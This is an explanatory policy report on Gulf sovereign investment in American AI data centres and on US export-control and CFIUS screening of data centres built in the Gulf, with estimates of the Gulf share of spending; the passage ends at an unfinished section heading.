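# Gulf money in American AI data centres, and American concern about building frontier data centres in the Gulf

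## What is the concern about where AI data centres are built?

The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar invest state money in American AI data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies create and run artificial-intelligence systems. American companies are also building or planning such data centres in the Gulf. American officials generally welcome the Gulf money, and an investor owned by a Gulf state may hold part of a data centre in Texas. But an American laboratory that wants a large cluster of chips in Abu Dhabi needs the US government's permission to have them shipped there, and until early 2025 officials were reluctant to give it.

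Abu Dhabi, the richest of the UAE's seven emirates, is involved in data centres both in America and at home. On 21 July 2026 Aligned Data Centers (2026), based in Plano, Texas, announced that the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX and its partners had completed their purchase of the whole firm at a value of about $40 billion. The buyers include BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, according to Tom's Hardware. The National (2025) reported that the Emirati company G42 was setting up a cluster in Abu Dhabi, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The chips for that cluster need American export licences, while those for Aligned's data centres in Dallas do not. Since Abu Dhabi is involved in both projects, distrust of the emirate cannot by itself explain the difference.

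The concern is what a foreign government could do, or fail to prevent, once some of the American economy's most valuable machines are on its territory. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper from a Washington think tank, describes several risks. Spies or insiders could steal AI models or sabotage equipment. Local law could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. The United States could come to depend on facilities that would be slow and costly to replace, which would let the host state win concessions by threatening access to them. An enemy could also attack the buildings, as Iran did on 1 March 2026, when its drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

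The paper does not estimate how likely any of this is. Later papers in the same project, which Google's charitable arm helps to fund, are meant to do that. It does not rule out foreign hosting, but considers which machines and kinds of work could go to which countries, and on what terms. The Middle East Institute, another Washington think tank, supports building in the Gulf much more strongly, because the region has the energy and capital that American AI companies need and would be running American chips. But it too writes that relying only on foreign partners would be an unacceptable strategic risk. The disagreement is mostly about how much to build there and what kinds of work to allow.

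### What a frontier data centre contains

"Frontier" models are the most capable AI models of the day, and frontier compute means the very large clusters of chips on which laboratories train, study and run them. In such a data centre, fast network links join racks of chips so that many thousands of chips can work on a single job. Cooling equipment, transformers and backup generators surround the racks. An attacker could stop an entire cluster by cutting off its cooling or power, without reaching the chips.

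Much of a frontier data centre's value is in what its machines store. Besides proprietary software and training data, they may hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other chips elsewhere.

The industry measures these sites by the electricity they can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and networking, draws about two kilowatts, a gigawatt can power about half a million chips. Washington has agreed to let Qatar receive up to 300,000 chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). On the same assumption, the full 300,000 would need about 0.6 gigawatts.

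One difference between the Texan and Emirati examples is size. Aligned has a little over 300 megawatts (0.3 gigawatts) running or planned in Dallas, by Converge Digest's count. Its sites across the Americas, from Atlanta to Chile, have about 6.4 gigawatts running or planned, according to The Real Deal's *BlackRock, MGX investing $5B into Aligned Data Centers to supercharge growth* (2026). Stargate UAE alone is to have one gigawatt, and the campus around it was planned for five. That single campus in Abu Dhabi would therefore have more than three-quarters as much capacity as all of Aligned's sites combined. Brookings considers this concentration of value in one place the new part of the problem, since intelligence services have targeted telecommunications and data infrastructure abroad for decades.

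### Training and inference

A data centre can do two broad kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training builds a model by using chips to process an enormous amount of data, often for weeks or months, and adjust the model's weights. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks.

Location matters more for inference than for training. Running inference close to users can shorten their wait for a reply, and it reduces the cost of moving data. No user is waiting on a training run, so a laboratory can train a model wherever it can get chips, power and a building. A company that wants to serve customers in the Middle East, East Africa or South Asia therefore has an obvious commercial reason to run inference in the Gulf, but it must have another reason to train its next model there, such as cheap electricity or a partner with money.

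Washington cannot neatly separate training, to be kept at home, from inference, to be allowed abroad. Laboratories also use inference in research, such as testing unreleased models, and that work has no more need to be near customers than training has. Running a model requires loading its weights onto machines in the data centre, so inference can also expose the weights to theft. Many of the same chips can do either job, so a site approved for one could later switch to the other without looking any different from outside.

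It is also unclear whether the new data centres will mostly be used for training or inference. The International Energy Agency wrote in 2026 that AI's energy use had "shifted decisively from training to inference", and the consultancy McKinsey expects inference to overtake training from 2027. Brookings cites both, but it also cites a 2025 report by the Electric Power Research Institute and the research group Epoch AI that found the trend unclear, because rising demand may also lead laboratories to train larger models.

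### Whose data centre is it?

People speak of "Gulf data centres" and "American data centres" as if each had one nationality. A data centre can have five, because "whose" and "where" cover five separate matters:

- **Finance:** who puts up the money, whether as a loan or in return for shares.
- **Ownership:** who holds the building, or the shares of the company that holds it. Owners take the profit and can sell. Depending on the size and terms of their stake, they may also choose directors.
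- **Operation:** who runs the place from day to day and decides who may enter it or log in to its machines.
- **Use:** whose models and programs the chips are running.
- **Territory:** which state the building stands in, and therefore whose courts, police, power grid and air defences it depends on.

Suppose a New York bank finances a new hall on Aligned's Dallas campus with a loan. Aligned's shareholders, including MGX, own the hall through the company, and Aligned's staff run it. A cloud provider rents the space and sells computing time to an AI laboratory, which runs its model on the chips. Abu Dhabi's money gives it a claim on part of the profit, but because the hall is in Texas, any court order for access to it would come from an American judge. Tenants often install and run their own servers, in which case they share the work of operation with the landlord.

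Even if American companies financed, owned, operated and used a data centre in Abu Dhabi, it would still be on Emirati territory. The operator, which may be neither the owner nor the customer, is best placed to keep intruders away from the model weights, but it is subject to the law of the host country.

Reports often blur these distinctions. The U.S. Department of Commerce wrote that up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips would go to data centres in the country "operated by U.S. companies". Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, says they would go to data centres "owned" by American companies. These are different, because an American company could operate a data centre that a Qatari company owns. The department made the agreement, so its wording is the better guide, and it doesn't specify who would own the data centres.

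### The Gulf funds and companies

Seven organisations come up often in this subject. Some are sovereign funds, which are investment funds owned by a state. Others are companies that build data centres or sell computing.

| Body | State | What it is | Its part in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Sovereign fund | Set up MGX; has invested in G42 |
| MGX | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Investment company | Buys stakes in AI firms and data centres; part-owner of Aligned |
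| G42 | UAE (Abu Dhabi) | Technology company | Leads the group building the Abu Dhabi campus |
| Public Investment Fund | Saudi Arabia | Sovereign fund | Backs Humain |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia | Technology company | Develops AI systems, cloud services and data centres |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | Sovereign fund | Invests Qatar's state wealth |
| Qai | Qatar | Technology company | Qatar's national AI company; may receive up to 100,000 American chips |

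MGX is the easiest to misclassify because it is a company in form but acts like a fund, buying stakes in other people's businesses. Bloomberg's *BlackRock's GIP Buys Aligned Data Centers in $40 Billion Bet* (2025) describes it as an AI investment company that Mubadala established. G42 is closer to an industrial firm. The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the Abu Dhabi campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), called G42 the UAE's "national AI champion".

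Broadly, the funds and MGX invest Gulf money in the United States, while G42, Humain and Qai want American chips in their own countries. But both groups have state backing, so a government can treat its investments and its efforts to get chips as parts of a single bargain.

### American controls on money and chips

Two American authorities deal with these flows. One is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, which reviews foreign investments for national-security risk. It covers purchases that give a foreigner control of an American business, and some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses. The committee can clear a deal, agree conditions with the parties or send the case to the president, who can block it. For many deals the parties can choose whether to notify the committee, but the law requires a filing for some, including certain large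 stakes bought by investors that a foreign state controls. The Middle East Institute considers the process too unpredictable for Gulf investors, and wants Washington to clarify what limits CFIUS might impose and to give Gulf states a faster route through review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, regulates chip exports. An export licence is its permission to ship a controlled item to a given country or user. Its November 2026 rule keeps a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are all in D:4. The requirement depends on the destination, so an American company needs a licence even for chips it plans to keep under its own control in Abu Dhabi. The rule also adds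 a licence requirement for five other countries, including Malaysia and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies operating there if the exporters file reports. The Gulf states are not among the five.

The November rule also reaches the user. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre, wherever it stands, will supply large amounts of computing power to a company with its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could otherwise rent over the internet the chips that it may not buy. (The rule calls them "SI" chips. Under an executive order, American government documents now write "super intelligence", or SI, where they used to write AI.)

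Gulf investors can usually put money into the United States unless the US government objects, but companies need its approval before sending advanced chips to the Gulf.

### Policy in December 2026

The US government now agrees to AI data centres in the Gulf more often than it did. In late 2024 Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that officials were scrambling to respond to a series of Gulf deals, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed building in the UAE and turned to American sites only after Washington expressed concern. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion rule, which would have limited AI chips country by country. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which BIS never enforced and formally removed in November 2026. Since May 2025 the administration has approved large projects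 in the Gulf, subject to security conditions, most recently with the Qatari agreement of 23 November 2026. But some resistance remains, and the new policy is not settled. Three days before the Qatari announcement, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad. He did not say how it would work or whom it would cover, according to *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026). The UAE has also been revising its plan for the five-gigawatt campus since the war with Iran, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026).

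## How much Gulf money is going into American data centres?

Gulf investors have joined many of the largest AI deals in the United States, but they probably supply only a few per cent of what American companies spend on data centres. Headline figures make the share look larger because they tend to give the size of a whole deal or of a pledge spread over many years. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. MGX's reported share was about $7 billion.

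### How the money gets there

Gulf investors can buy part of a data-centre company or project, or pay for the land and power plants that data centres need. They can also buy shares in an AI laboratory, which spends much of what it raises on computing.

| Date | Deal | Gulf investors | Whole deal | Gulf part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Stargate | MGX | $100bn at first, $500bn planned | About $7bn, as reported |
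| March 2025 | Power plants for data centres | ADQ (Abu Dhabi) | $5bn at first, over $25bn planned | Half |
| January–February 2026 | Shares in xAI | Humain, MGX | $20bn | Humain $3bn; MGX unclear |
| February 2026 | Shares in Anthropic | MGX | $30bn | Unclear |
| March 2026 | Shares in OpenAI | MGX | $122bn | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Shares in Anthropic | MGX | $65bn | Unclear |
| July 2026 | Purchase of Aligned | MGX, Kuwait Investment Authority | About $40bn, plus $5bn for growth | Unclear |

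MGX was expected to contribute $7 billion to Stargate, but it may not have paid all of it. The figure comes from reports by The Information and S&P Global, which Ithildin's *Stargate LLC* summarises. According to these reports, MGX and Oracle took stakes of about 10 per cent each, and SoftBank and OpenAI about 40 per cent each. The four were to provide roughly $52 billion of the first $100 billion, and other investors and lenders were to provide the rest. The OECD's *The Stargate Project* (2026) also lists MGX among the four initial shareholders. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) reported that SoftBank would raise the debt.

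MGX has a share in Stargate, but it does not necessarily help to pay for every site that carries the name. For example, OpenAI has chosen SB Energy, a SoftBank company, to build and run a 1.2-gigawatt Stargate data centre in Milam County, Texas. In January 2026 OpenAI and SoftBank agreed to put $500 million each into SB Energy, and the American investment firm Ares provided another $800 million, according to OpenAI (2026).

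The Aligned purchase is better documented. MGX and BlackRock made it partly through the AI Infrastructure Partnership (AIP), an investment group they founded with Microsoft and Nvidia. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, names the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek as AIP's main financial backers, so a second Gulf state has money in the deal. Milbank (2026), another law firm, says it advised the Kuwaiti fund's infrastructure arm, Wren House, on the purchase.

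However, most of the $40 billion did not pay for new data centres. It is Aligned's enterprise value, which includes the company's debts as well as its shares, and the money for the shares went to the previous owners, a group of funds run by the Australian firm Macquarie. The buyers committed a further $5 billion for construction when the deal closed, according to Aligned. The sellers may reinvest their proceeds in other data centres, but they don't have to.

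The power and property deals are mostly plans. In March 2025 ADQ, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and the American investor Energy Capital Partners announced an equal partnership to build power plants, mainly in the United States, for data centres and other heavy electricity users. ADQ has since become part of L'imad, another Abu Dhabi fund, according to *The Domestic Considerations of Gulf Sovereign Wealth Funds*, an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. In January 2025 the Dubai property developer Damac pledged at least $20 billion for American data centres. Damac is a private company, so its pledge is not state money.

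The largest sums are in AI laboratories. Ya Libnan's *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report, lists four funding rounds that MGX joined between January and May 2026, which raised $237 billion in total. MGX co-led two of them. *The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Humain put $3 billion into the xAI round and received SpaceX shares when xAI and SpaceX later merged. The Qatar Investment Authority and Oman's sovereign fund invested in xAI in December 2024.

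A laboratory can spend this money on anything, including salaries, but computing is one of its biggest costs. Anthropic said it would use the $65 billion from its May round to expand its computing capacity. The owner of a data centre can then borrow against the rent the laboratory has agreed to pay. Some dollars may therefore appear in several deals. If MGX buys new OpenAI shares and OpenAI invests the proceeds in SB Energy, adding the two investments together counts the money twice.

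### MGX's $49 billion fund

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had raised $49 billion for its first fund, above its target of $45 billion, according to Nagraj (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*. The fund is one of the largest ever raised for AI, but it should not all be counted as Gulf state money for American data centres.

Some of the money is not from the Gulf. In a statement quoted by Reddy, MGX describes investors from "the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe". Dina (2026) reported in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* that Abu Dhabi had previously invested its own wealth and had not relied on outsiders in this way. MGX chooses the investments, so the fund gives Abu Dhabi influence over more money than the emirate puts in.

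Not all of the fund's money will go to the United States or to data centres, either. The fund has bought into 14 companies. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target* lists OpenAI and the North American business of Vantage Data Centers among them, along with TikTok, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and the Emirati data-centre company Khazna.

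The $49 billion also consists of commitments, which are promises to pay when the manager asks for the money, usually over several years. MGX plans to invest up to $10 billion a year, according to *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资* (卜), a Chinese-language article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. In the longer term, it aims to manage more than $100 billion, as Bloomberg reported in February 2026 in *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet*.

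### Why builders want it

American technology companies are spending more on data centres than even they can easily pay for out of profits. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud businesses, at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026, and forecasts about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Capital spending covers long-lasting things such as buildings and chips. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) estimated that about three-quarters of it would be for AI.

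Spending forecasts have risen quickly. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc forecast that five companies would spend just over $600 billion in 2026. By the spring, Yahoo Finance's *'Magnificent 7' Earnings Rush Reveals AI Spending Surge* (2026) put the figure at $725 billion for only four of them.

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs tens of billions of dollars. In September 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank said Stargate had plans for nearly seven gigawatts at a cost of over $400 billion, or about $57 billion a gigawatt (SoftBank, 2025). Stargate's full target is ten gigawatts for $500 billion, or $50 billion a gigawatt. At these prices, MGX's entire fund would buy about one gigawatt.

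Aligned's buyers valued its 6.4 gigawatts at $40 billion, or about $6 billion a gigawatt. This looks far cheaper partly because much of that capacity has not been built yet, and because the valuation excludes the tenants' chips, the most expensive part of an AI data centre.

Companies can borrow much of what they need, and hyperscalers increasingly do. But lenders usually want a project's owners to invest some of their own money, which absorbs the first losses if the project fails. Gulf funds can provide that money and wait many years for a return. AIP, for example, hopes to raise $30 billion from investors and, with loans, support up to $100 billion of projects. At that ratio, each dollar a Gulf fund invests supports up to $3.33 of spending.

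Companies without a hyperscaler's profits need outside money most. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, points to "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips. They have weaker credit and pay more to borrow, so a rise in interest rates can stop a project. SemiAnalysis argues that Gulf money can help both neoclouds and hyperscalers, whose projects have sometimes become too large for one company to fund. By August 2026, The Next Web's *Nvidia stopped funding the AI boom alone, Saudi banks cannot fund theirs* described capital and local consent, rather than chips, as the main limits on building.

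On Vanguard's figures, the hyperscalers' spending rises by $361 billion between 2025 and 2026. Gulf sovereign funds are likely to invest well under half of that increase in 2026, across all industries and countries. Latitude Media's *The Middle East is embracing AI* therefore overstates the supply when it says the Gulf offers the American industry "nearly bottomless low-cost investment capital".

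### What share the Gulf supplies

The Gulf share has to be estimated, because sovereign investment and data-centre spending are counted separately. *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war* (Martin, 2026) cites a forecast by Global SWF, a consultancy that tracks state investors, that Gulf sovereign funds will invest $136 billion worldwide in 2026. It also reports that nearly half of their investment has gone to the United States. If that proportion holds, the United States will receive at most $68 billion. Even if all of it went into data centres, it would equal less than 9 per cent of the hyperscalers' $777 billion.

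The true share must be lower, because the $68 billion covers every industry. In 2025, Mubadala, the Kuwait Investment Authority and the Qatar Investment Authority put a combined $22.9 billion into "AI and digitalisation", according to Gulf News' *Sovereign wealth funds pour $66 billion into AI*. Their total investments came to $55.8 billion, based on figures reported by EnterpriseAM, so about 41 per cent went to digital businesses. The same proportion of $68 billion would be $28 billion, or between 3 and 4 per cent of the hyperscalers' spending.

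This estimate is rough, and several of its errors push it upwards. These three funds were the leading digital investors in the region, so the other Gulf funds probably put a smaller proportion into the sector. "Digitalisation" covers much more than data centres. The total also includes money spent on buying existing companies, which doesn't build anything new, and the hyperscalers' budgets exclude spending by other builders.

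Other errors make the estimated share too low. The hyperscalers' budgets include data centres outside the United States. The sovereign-fund count leaves out private companies such as Damac and can miss Gulf money that passes through other firms' funds. Even so, a share of a few per cent is much more plausible than 20 or 30 per cent, which would require several times as much Gulf money as the United States receives for all purposes.

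Gulf investment in the United States is also small compared with what AI companies raise. In the first half of 2026 Gulf funds committed $53.9 billion, almost half of it in the United States, according to Global SWF (2026). AI companies raised $416.6 billion over the same months. If all the Gulf money committed in the United States had gone to AI companies, it would have made up at most 6.5 per cent of that total.

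Some builders rely on Gulf money much more than others. IEEE ComSoc notes that the hyperscalers still have very strong balance sheets, and any of them could probably replace a Gulf partner. In Stargate, by contrast, MGX's reported $7 billion was about 13 per cent of what the four founding shareholders were to put in. A laboratory that loses money and must return to investors every few months has more reason to keep a large backer happy, which might give that backer more leverage.

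### Pledges and spending

Gulf governments have promised the United States far larger sums than these. In March 2025 the White House announced that the UAE would invest $1.4 trillion over ten years. In May 2025 it valued an economic agreement with Qatar at "at least $1.2 trillion". Saudi Arabia promised $600 billion that year and in November raised the figure to almost $1 trillion.

These totals measure different things, and none is a budget for data centres. The Emirati pledge covers energy and manufacturing as well as AI. The Qatari total is for "economic exchange", which includes trade, so Qatar Airways' orders for Boeing aircraft count towards it. Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* also reports an Emirati plan to expand the country's American portfolio to $440 billion over a decade. That target is for the value of the holdings, which can rise with market prices even if the UAE invests nothing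 new.

Recorded investment is much smaller:

| | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UAE pledge | $140bn a year on average | UAE investment in the United States, all industries |
| All state investors, 2025 | $132bn | Investment in the United States, all industries |
| Seven largest Gulf funds, 2025 | $119bn | Investment worldwide, all industries |
| All state investors, 2025 | $66bn | AI and digital infrastructure worldwide |

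The world's sovereign funds and public pension funds together invested $132 billion in the United States in 2025, according to Reuters (2026). The UAE would have to invest more than that there every year to fulfil its pledge at an even pace. The three largest Abu Dhabi investors in EnterpriseAM's list, Mubadala, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and ADQ, invested $56.5 billion worldwide in 2025. Emirati companies can contribute too, and the UAE may be planning to invest more in later years, but the pledge is still a poor guide to how much will arrive in any one year.

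The Saudi case is similar. The Public Investment Fund invested $36.2 billion in 2025, and at that rate would take almost 28 years to reach $1 trillion. About 80 per cent of that year's total went on buying the American video-game company Electronic Arts, a deal that brings Saudi money to the United States but doesn't pay for AI chips.

*The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, which uses the $66 billion estimate, notes that the total for the seven Gulf funds includes capital commitments and announced partnerships as well as completed deals. Global SWF (2026) put that total at $119 billion in its annual summary, while Gulf News reported $126 billion. The lower figure fits better with the 43 per cent share of worldwide state investment that both sources give.

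The $66 billion was not all for AI in a strict sense, either. Global SWF also calculated that state investors had put only $21 billion into AI over the past six years combined. If both figures are right, at least two-thirds of the $66 billion went to other digital businesses, or to infrastructure that the narrower count leaves out. The $21 billion may or may not include data centres.

### The effect of the war

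When the war with Iran began, many observers expected Gulf funds to invest less abroad. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil exports, so exporters could not sell part of their output. According to Harici (2026), the World Bank cut its forecast for Gulf growth in 2026 to 1.3 per cent, from 4.4 per cent in 2025, and expected the economies of Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 5 per cent. In March, DW's *No more big spenders* (2026) reported that the Gulf states might spend more closer to home.

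So far investment has risen instead. The five busiest Gulf funds spent almost $26 billion from March to May, faster than their average over the previous five years, according to Semafor's *Gulf funds step up dealmaking despite Iran war* (2026). The $53.9 billion invested in the first half of the year was a record. The United States remained by far the main destination, with China second at 17 per cent, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026).

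The funds' existing wealth helps to explain this. State-controlled funds in the six Gulf monarchies hold about $5.7 trillion, according to The National (2026), so the $26 billion was less than half of one per cent of their assets. They can keep investing through a bad year for oil by selling other holdings or borrowing. Large deals also take months to negotiate, so some of the 2026 figures reflect decisions the funds made before the war. The buyers of Aligned, for example, agreed their purchase in October 2025.

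The forecast of $136 billion for the whole year is less certain than the recorded total for the first half. To reach it, Gulf funds would have to invest about $82 billion between July and December, about 50% more than in the first half. Mubadala did speed up, with its total rising from $15.2 billion at the end of June to $26.2 billion by early October.

A longer war could still redirect the money, though the effect would vary by fund. In an October 2026 analysis for AGSI, Robert Mogielnicki judges that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund is likely to help pay for infrastructure and defence at home. The fund already holds many domestic assets and was shifting towards domestic investment before the war. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority has almost no domestic holdings, so a similar shift would be a major change for it. American builders are therefore more likely to lose Saudi money first,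 but most of the large deals so far have depended on Abu Dhabi.

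## What say does that money give a Gulf state, and how does Washington screen it?

A Gulf fund's say in an American data-centre company depends on its votes and on what it negotiates with the other shareholders, so two funds that pay the same price for equal stakes can have very different powers. American officials therefore examine an investor's rights as well as the size of its stake.

### What an investor gets

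A passive investor may vote its shares, but it has no board seat and no veto over how managers run the business. An investor with a board seat takes part in the larger decisions and sees the papers that directors receive, but the other directors can outvote its nominee. A controlling investor can decide important matters itself, such as the budget, the choice of managers or the sale of a site.

The usual position in a company that rents out data-centre space is roughly this, though shareholders can agree on other terms:

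| | Passive stake | Board seat without control | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Regular financial results | Budgets and business plans too | All the company's books |
| Technical information | None | Whatever reaches the board | Can decide who sees it |
| The building | No right to enter | Perhaps an escorted visit | Can choose the managers who decide who enters |
| Customers' machines | No access | No access | No right to log in, but could order the power cut |

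American rules treat a company's financial information differently from its technical information. A 2018 pilot rule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 801.208 Material nonpublic technical information*, excluded "financial information regarding the performance of an entity" from its definition of technical information. FindLaw's *§ 31.800.232 Material nonpublic technical information* gives an example from the later rules, in which a company tells a fund that it has finished a prototype but gives no technical details, so the fund does not have access to technical information in the legal sense.

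A foreign investor can control a company without owning a majority of it. *§ 800.208 Control*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), defines control as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, "whether or not exercised". A foreign investor with 9 per cent of the shares has control if it can veto the dismissal of senior executives, as does one with 7 per cent that can end the company's significant contracts. But an investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not have control if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders, such as a right to buy more shares when the company issues new ones.

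Officials also consider whether several investors are acting together or answer to the same foreign state. Abu Dhabi has several investment companies, and stakes that look small separately could amount to control if the companies voted together.

### Why part-owners can't simply walk in

A tenant that runs its own servers keeps the passwords and encryption keys, and the landlord provides only the space, power and cooling. Owning shares in the landlord does not entitle a shareholder to enter the data hall or give orders to the staff. To copy a model's weights, the shareholder's agents would have to break into the tenant's systems, or reach the machines and defeat their protections. To stop the model, they would have to get someone to cut off the electricity or cooling, and a fund with a fifth of the votes can't appoint the managers who give such orders.

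A controlling owner could go further by choosing managers who would let its agents into the building or cut the power to a data hall. Either act would probably breach the lease. If the power were cut, the tenant could ask an American judge to order it restored, but the tenant's work would stop in the meantime.

People who own no shares in a data centre can also threaten its security. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, warns that foreign adversaries may target American data centres for their sensitive data and advanced chips, and that the sites depend on control systems that outsiders could manipulate. A contractor who maintains the cooling controls may therefore be a greater threat than a large but passive shareholder.

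Shares in an AI laboratory can bring an investor closer to the technology than shares in the company that leases it data centres. A laboratory's directors may hear about unreleased models and research plans, although they don't need copies of the model weights to do their job. The terms of MGX's shares in OpenAI and Anthropic therefore matter more than the size of the funding rounds.

### Which investments CFIUS reviews

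CFIUS brings together the Treasury, six other departments and two White House offices. It can review deals in any industry that give a foreigner control of an American business, but it can review smaller stakes only in "TID U.S. businesses", which are involved with critical technologies, certain critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data.

The committee can review a stake without control in one of these businesses if, according to FindLaw, it gives the investor access to important non-public technical information, a place on the board (even as an observer), or a part in substantive decisions other than by voting its shares. It cannot review a foreign investor's stake that carries neither control nor any of these rights.

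A Gulf investor can also avoid a CFIUS review by investing through an American-run fund. eCFR's *§ 800.307 Specific clarification for investment funds* allows a foreign backer to sit on a fund's advisory board without triggering a review if an American manager alone runs the fund and the backer gets no technical information and no say over its investments. The Kuwait Investment Authority's money in AIP might qualify, depending on its terms. MGX's own fund would not, because MGX is a foreign manager. CFIUS can still ask who a fund's backers are, and the law firm Covington (2023) advised funds to have that information ready, because the parties have only three days to answer once a full review has begun.

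A state-backed investor must file in two situations. The first is when a foreign government holds at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25 per cent of a TID business, according to Pearl Cohen, another law firm. The second, which applies to any foreign investor, is when the business develops or makes critical technology that it would need American permission to export to that investor. This test has no 25 per cent minimum. Under eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations*, the parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The committee can waive the filing requirement based on state ownership for an investor that shows its government does not direct its investments, but it granted no such waivers in 2025, according to CFIUS's annual report to Congress.

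### How a review works

1. **Filing.** The parties send in either a short declaration or a longer notice. The committee has 30 days to respond to a declaration, and it cleared 92 of the 140 that it received in 2025. For most of the others it asked for a full notice.
2. **Review.** For a notice, officials have up to 45 days to examine the deal.
3. **Investigation.** They can take another 45 days if they need them, and 15 more in extraordinary circumstances. A deal that gives a foreign government control goes to this stage unless officials decide that it won't harm national security. In 2025 they investigated 114 of 207 notices.
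4. **Decision.** If the committee neither clears the deal nor agrees conditions, the president has 15 days to decide. Besides blocking a deal, he can order the investor to sell what it has already bought, and he must announce the decision publicly.

These stages take at most 120 days in total, but a difficult case can take longer because the parties may withdraw their notice and file again. Parties withdrew 61 notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually after officials told them the deal posed a security risk. Gaps in government funding also paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total that year.

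CFIUS attached conditions when it cleared 15 of the 2025 notices, or about 7 per cent. Several of the kinds of conditions it lists for that year would suit a data centre. A company might have to separate its computer networks from the investor's, keep its equipment in the United States, or accept a security officer or director whom the government has approved. It might also need permission before foreign visitors enter or the investor gets more shares or rights.

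A cleared deal normally has a "safe harbour", which means that neither the committee nor the president will reopen it. The exceptions include false information in the filing and a serious breach of the conditions.

### A Gulf fund buys 20 per cent

Suppose an Abu Dhabi government fund wants 20 per cent of the votes in a Texan data-centre company. If it signs an irrevocable agreement to stay passive, it won't have control, even if it keeps a few standard protections. The regulations include almost exactly this example. Unless the fund also gets one of the three rights in a TID business, the committee can't review the purchase.

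A board seat would make the deal reviewable if the Texan company counted as a TID business, which depends on the infrastructure it runs, the personal data it holds and the technology it develops. The critical technology part of the definition may not apply to a company that only houses other companies' chips, because it doesn't design or make them.

Even then, the fund wouldn't have to file under the state-ownership test, because 20 per cent is below the 25 per cent threshold. It might choose to file anyway, because clearance would give it the safe harbour. Otherwise, officials could demand a review years later, and the fund might have to sell at a bad moment.

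If the fund insisted on a veto over the budget and the chief executive, it would have control despite holding only a fifth of the votes. Since Abu Dhabi owns the fund, the case would normally go to a full investigation. Officials might ask the fund to give up the veto or accept an approved security officer. If no conditions could deal with the risk, officials could refer the purchase to the president.

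### The Gulf record

Emirati investors accounted for 61 notices to the committee between 2023 and 2025, the third most after investors from China (92) and Japan (62). Saudi investors accounted for ten and Qatari investors for five. These figures count a deal again if the parties withdrew and refiled it. In those three years the committee received only 12 notices, from all countries, in the category that includes computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, though it may have counted some data-centre owners under property instead.

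It is much harder to find out what happened to the Gulf deals. The law requires the committee to keep even the existence of a filing confidential, and its published figures don't break conditions down by country, so the figures can't show whether Aligned's buyers filed or what conditions they might have agreed to.

According to press reports in 2023, American officials made Prosperity7, a venture fund of the Saudi state oil company Aramco, sell its shares in Rain AI, a Californian start-up that designed AI chips. Rain developed the kind of technology that the committee is meant to protect, so the case is little evidence of how it would treat a passive stake in a data-centre building.

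A Gulf investor can also lose its investment after CFIUS has approved it. In 2006 the committee cleared DP World, a company owned by the government of Dubai, to buy terminals at American ports. Congress objected so strongly that the company agreed to sell them to an American owner.

### An easier route for favoured investors

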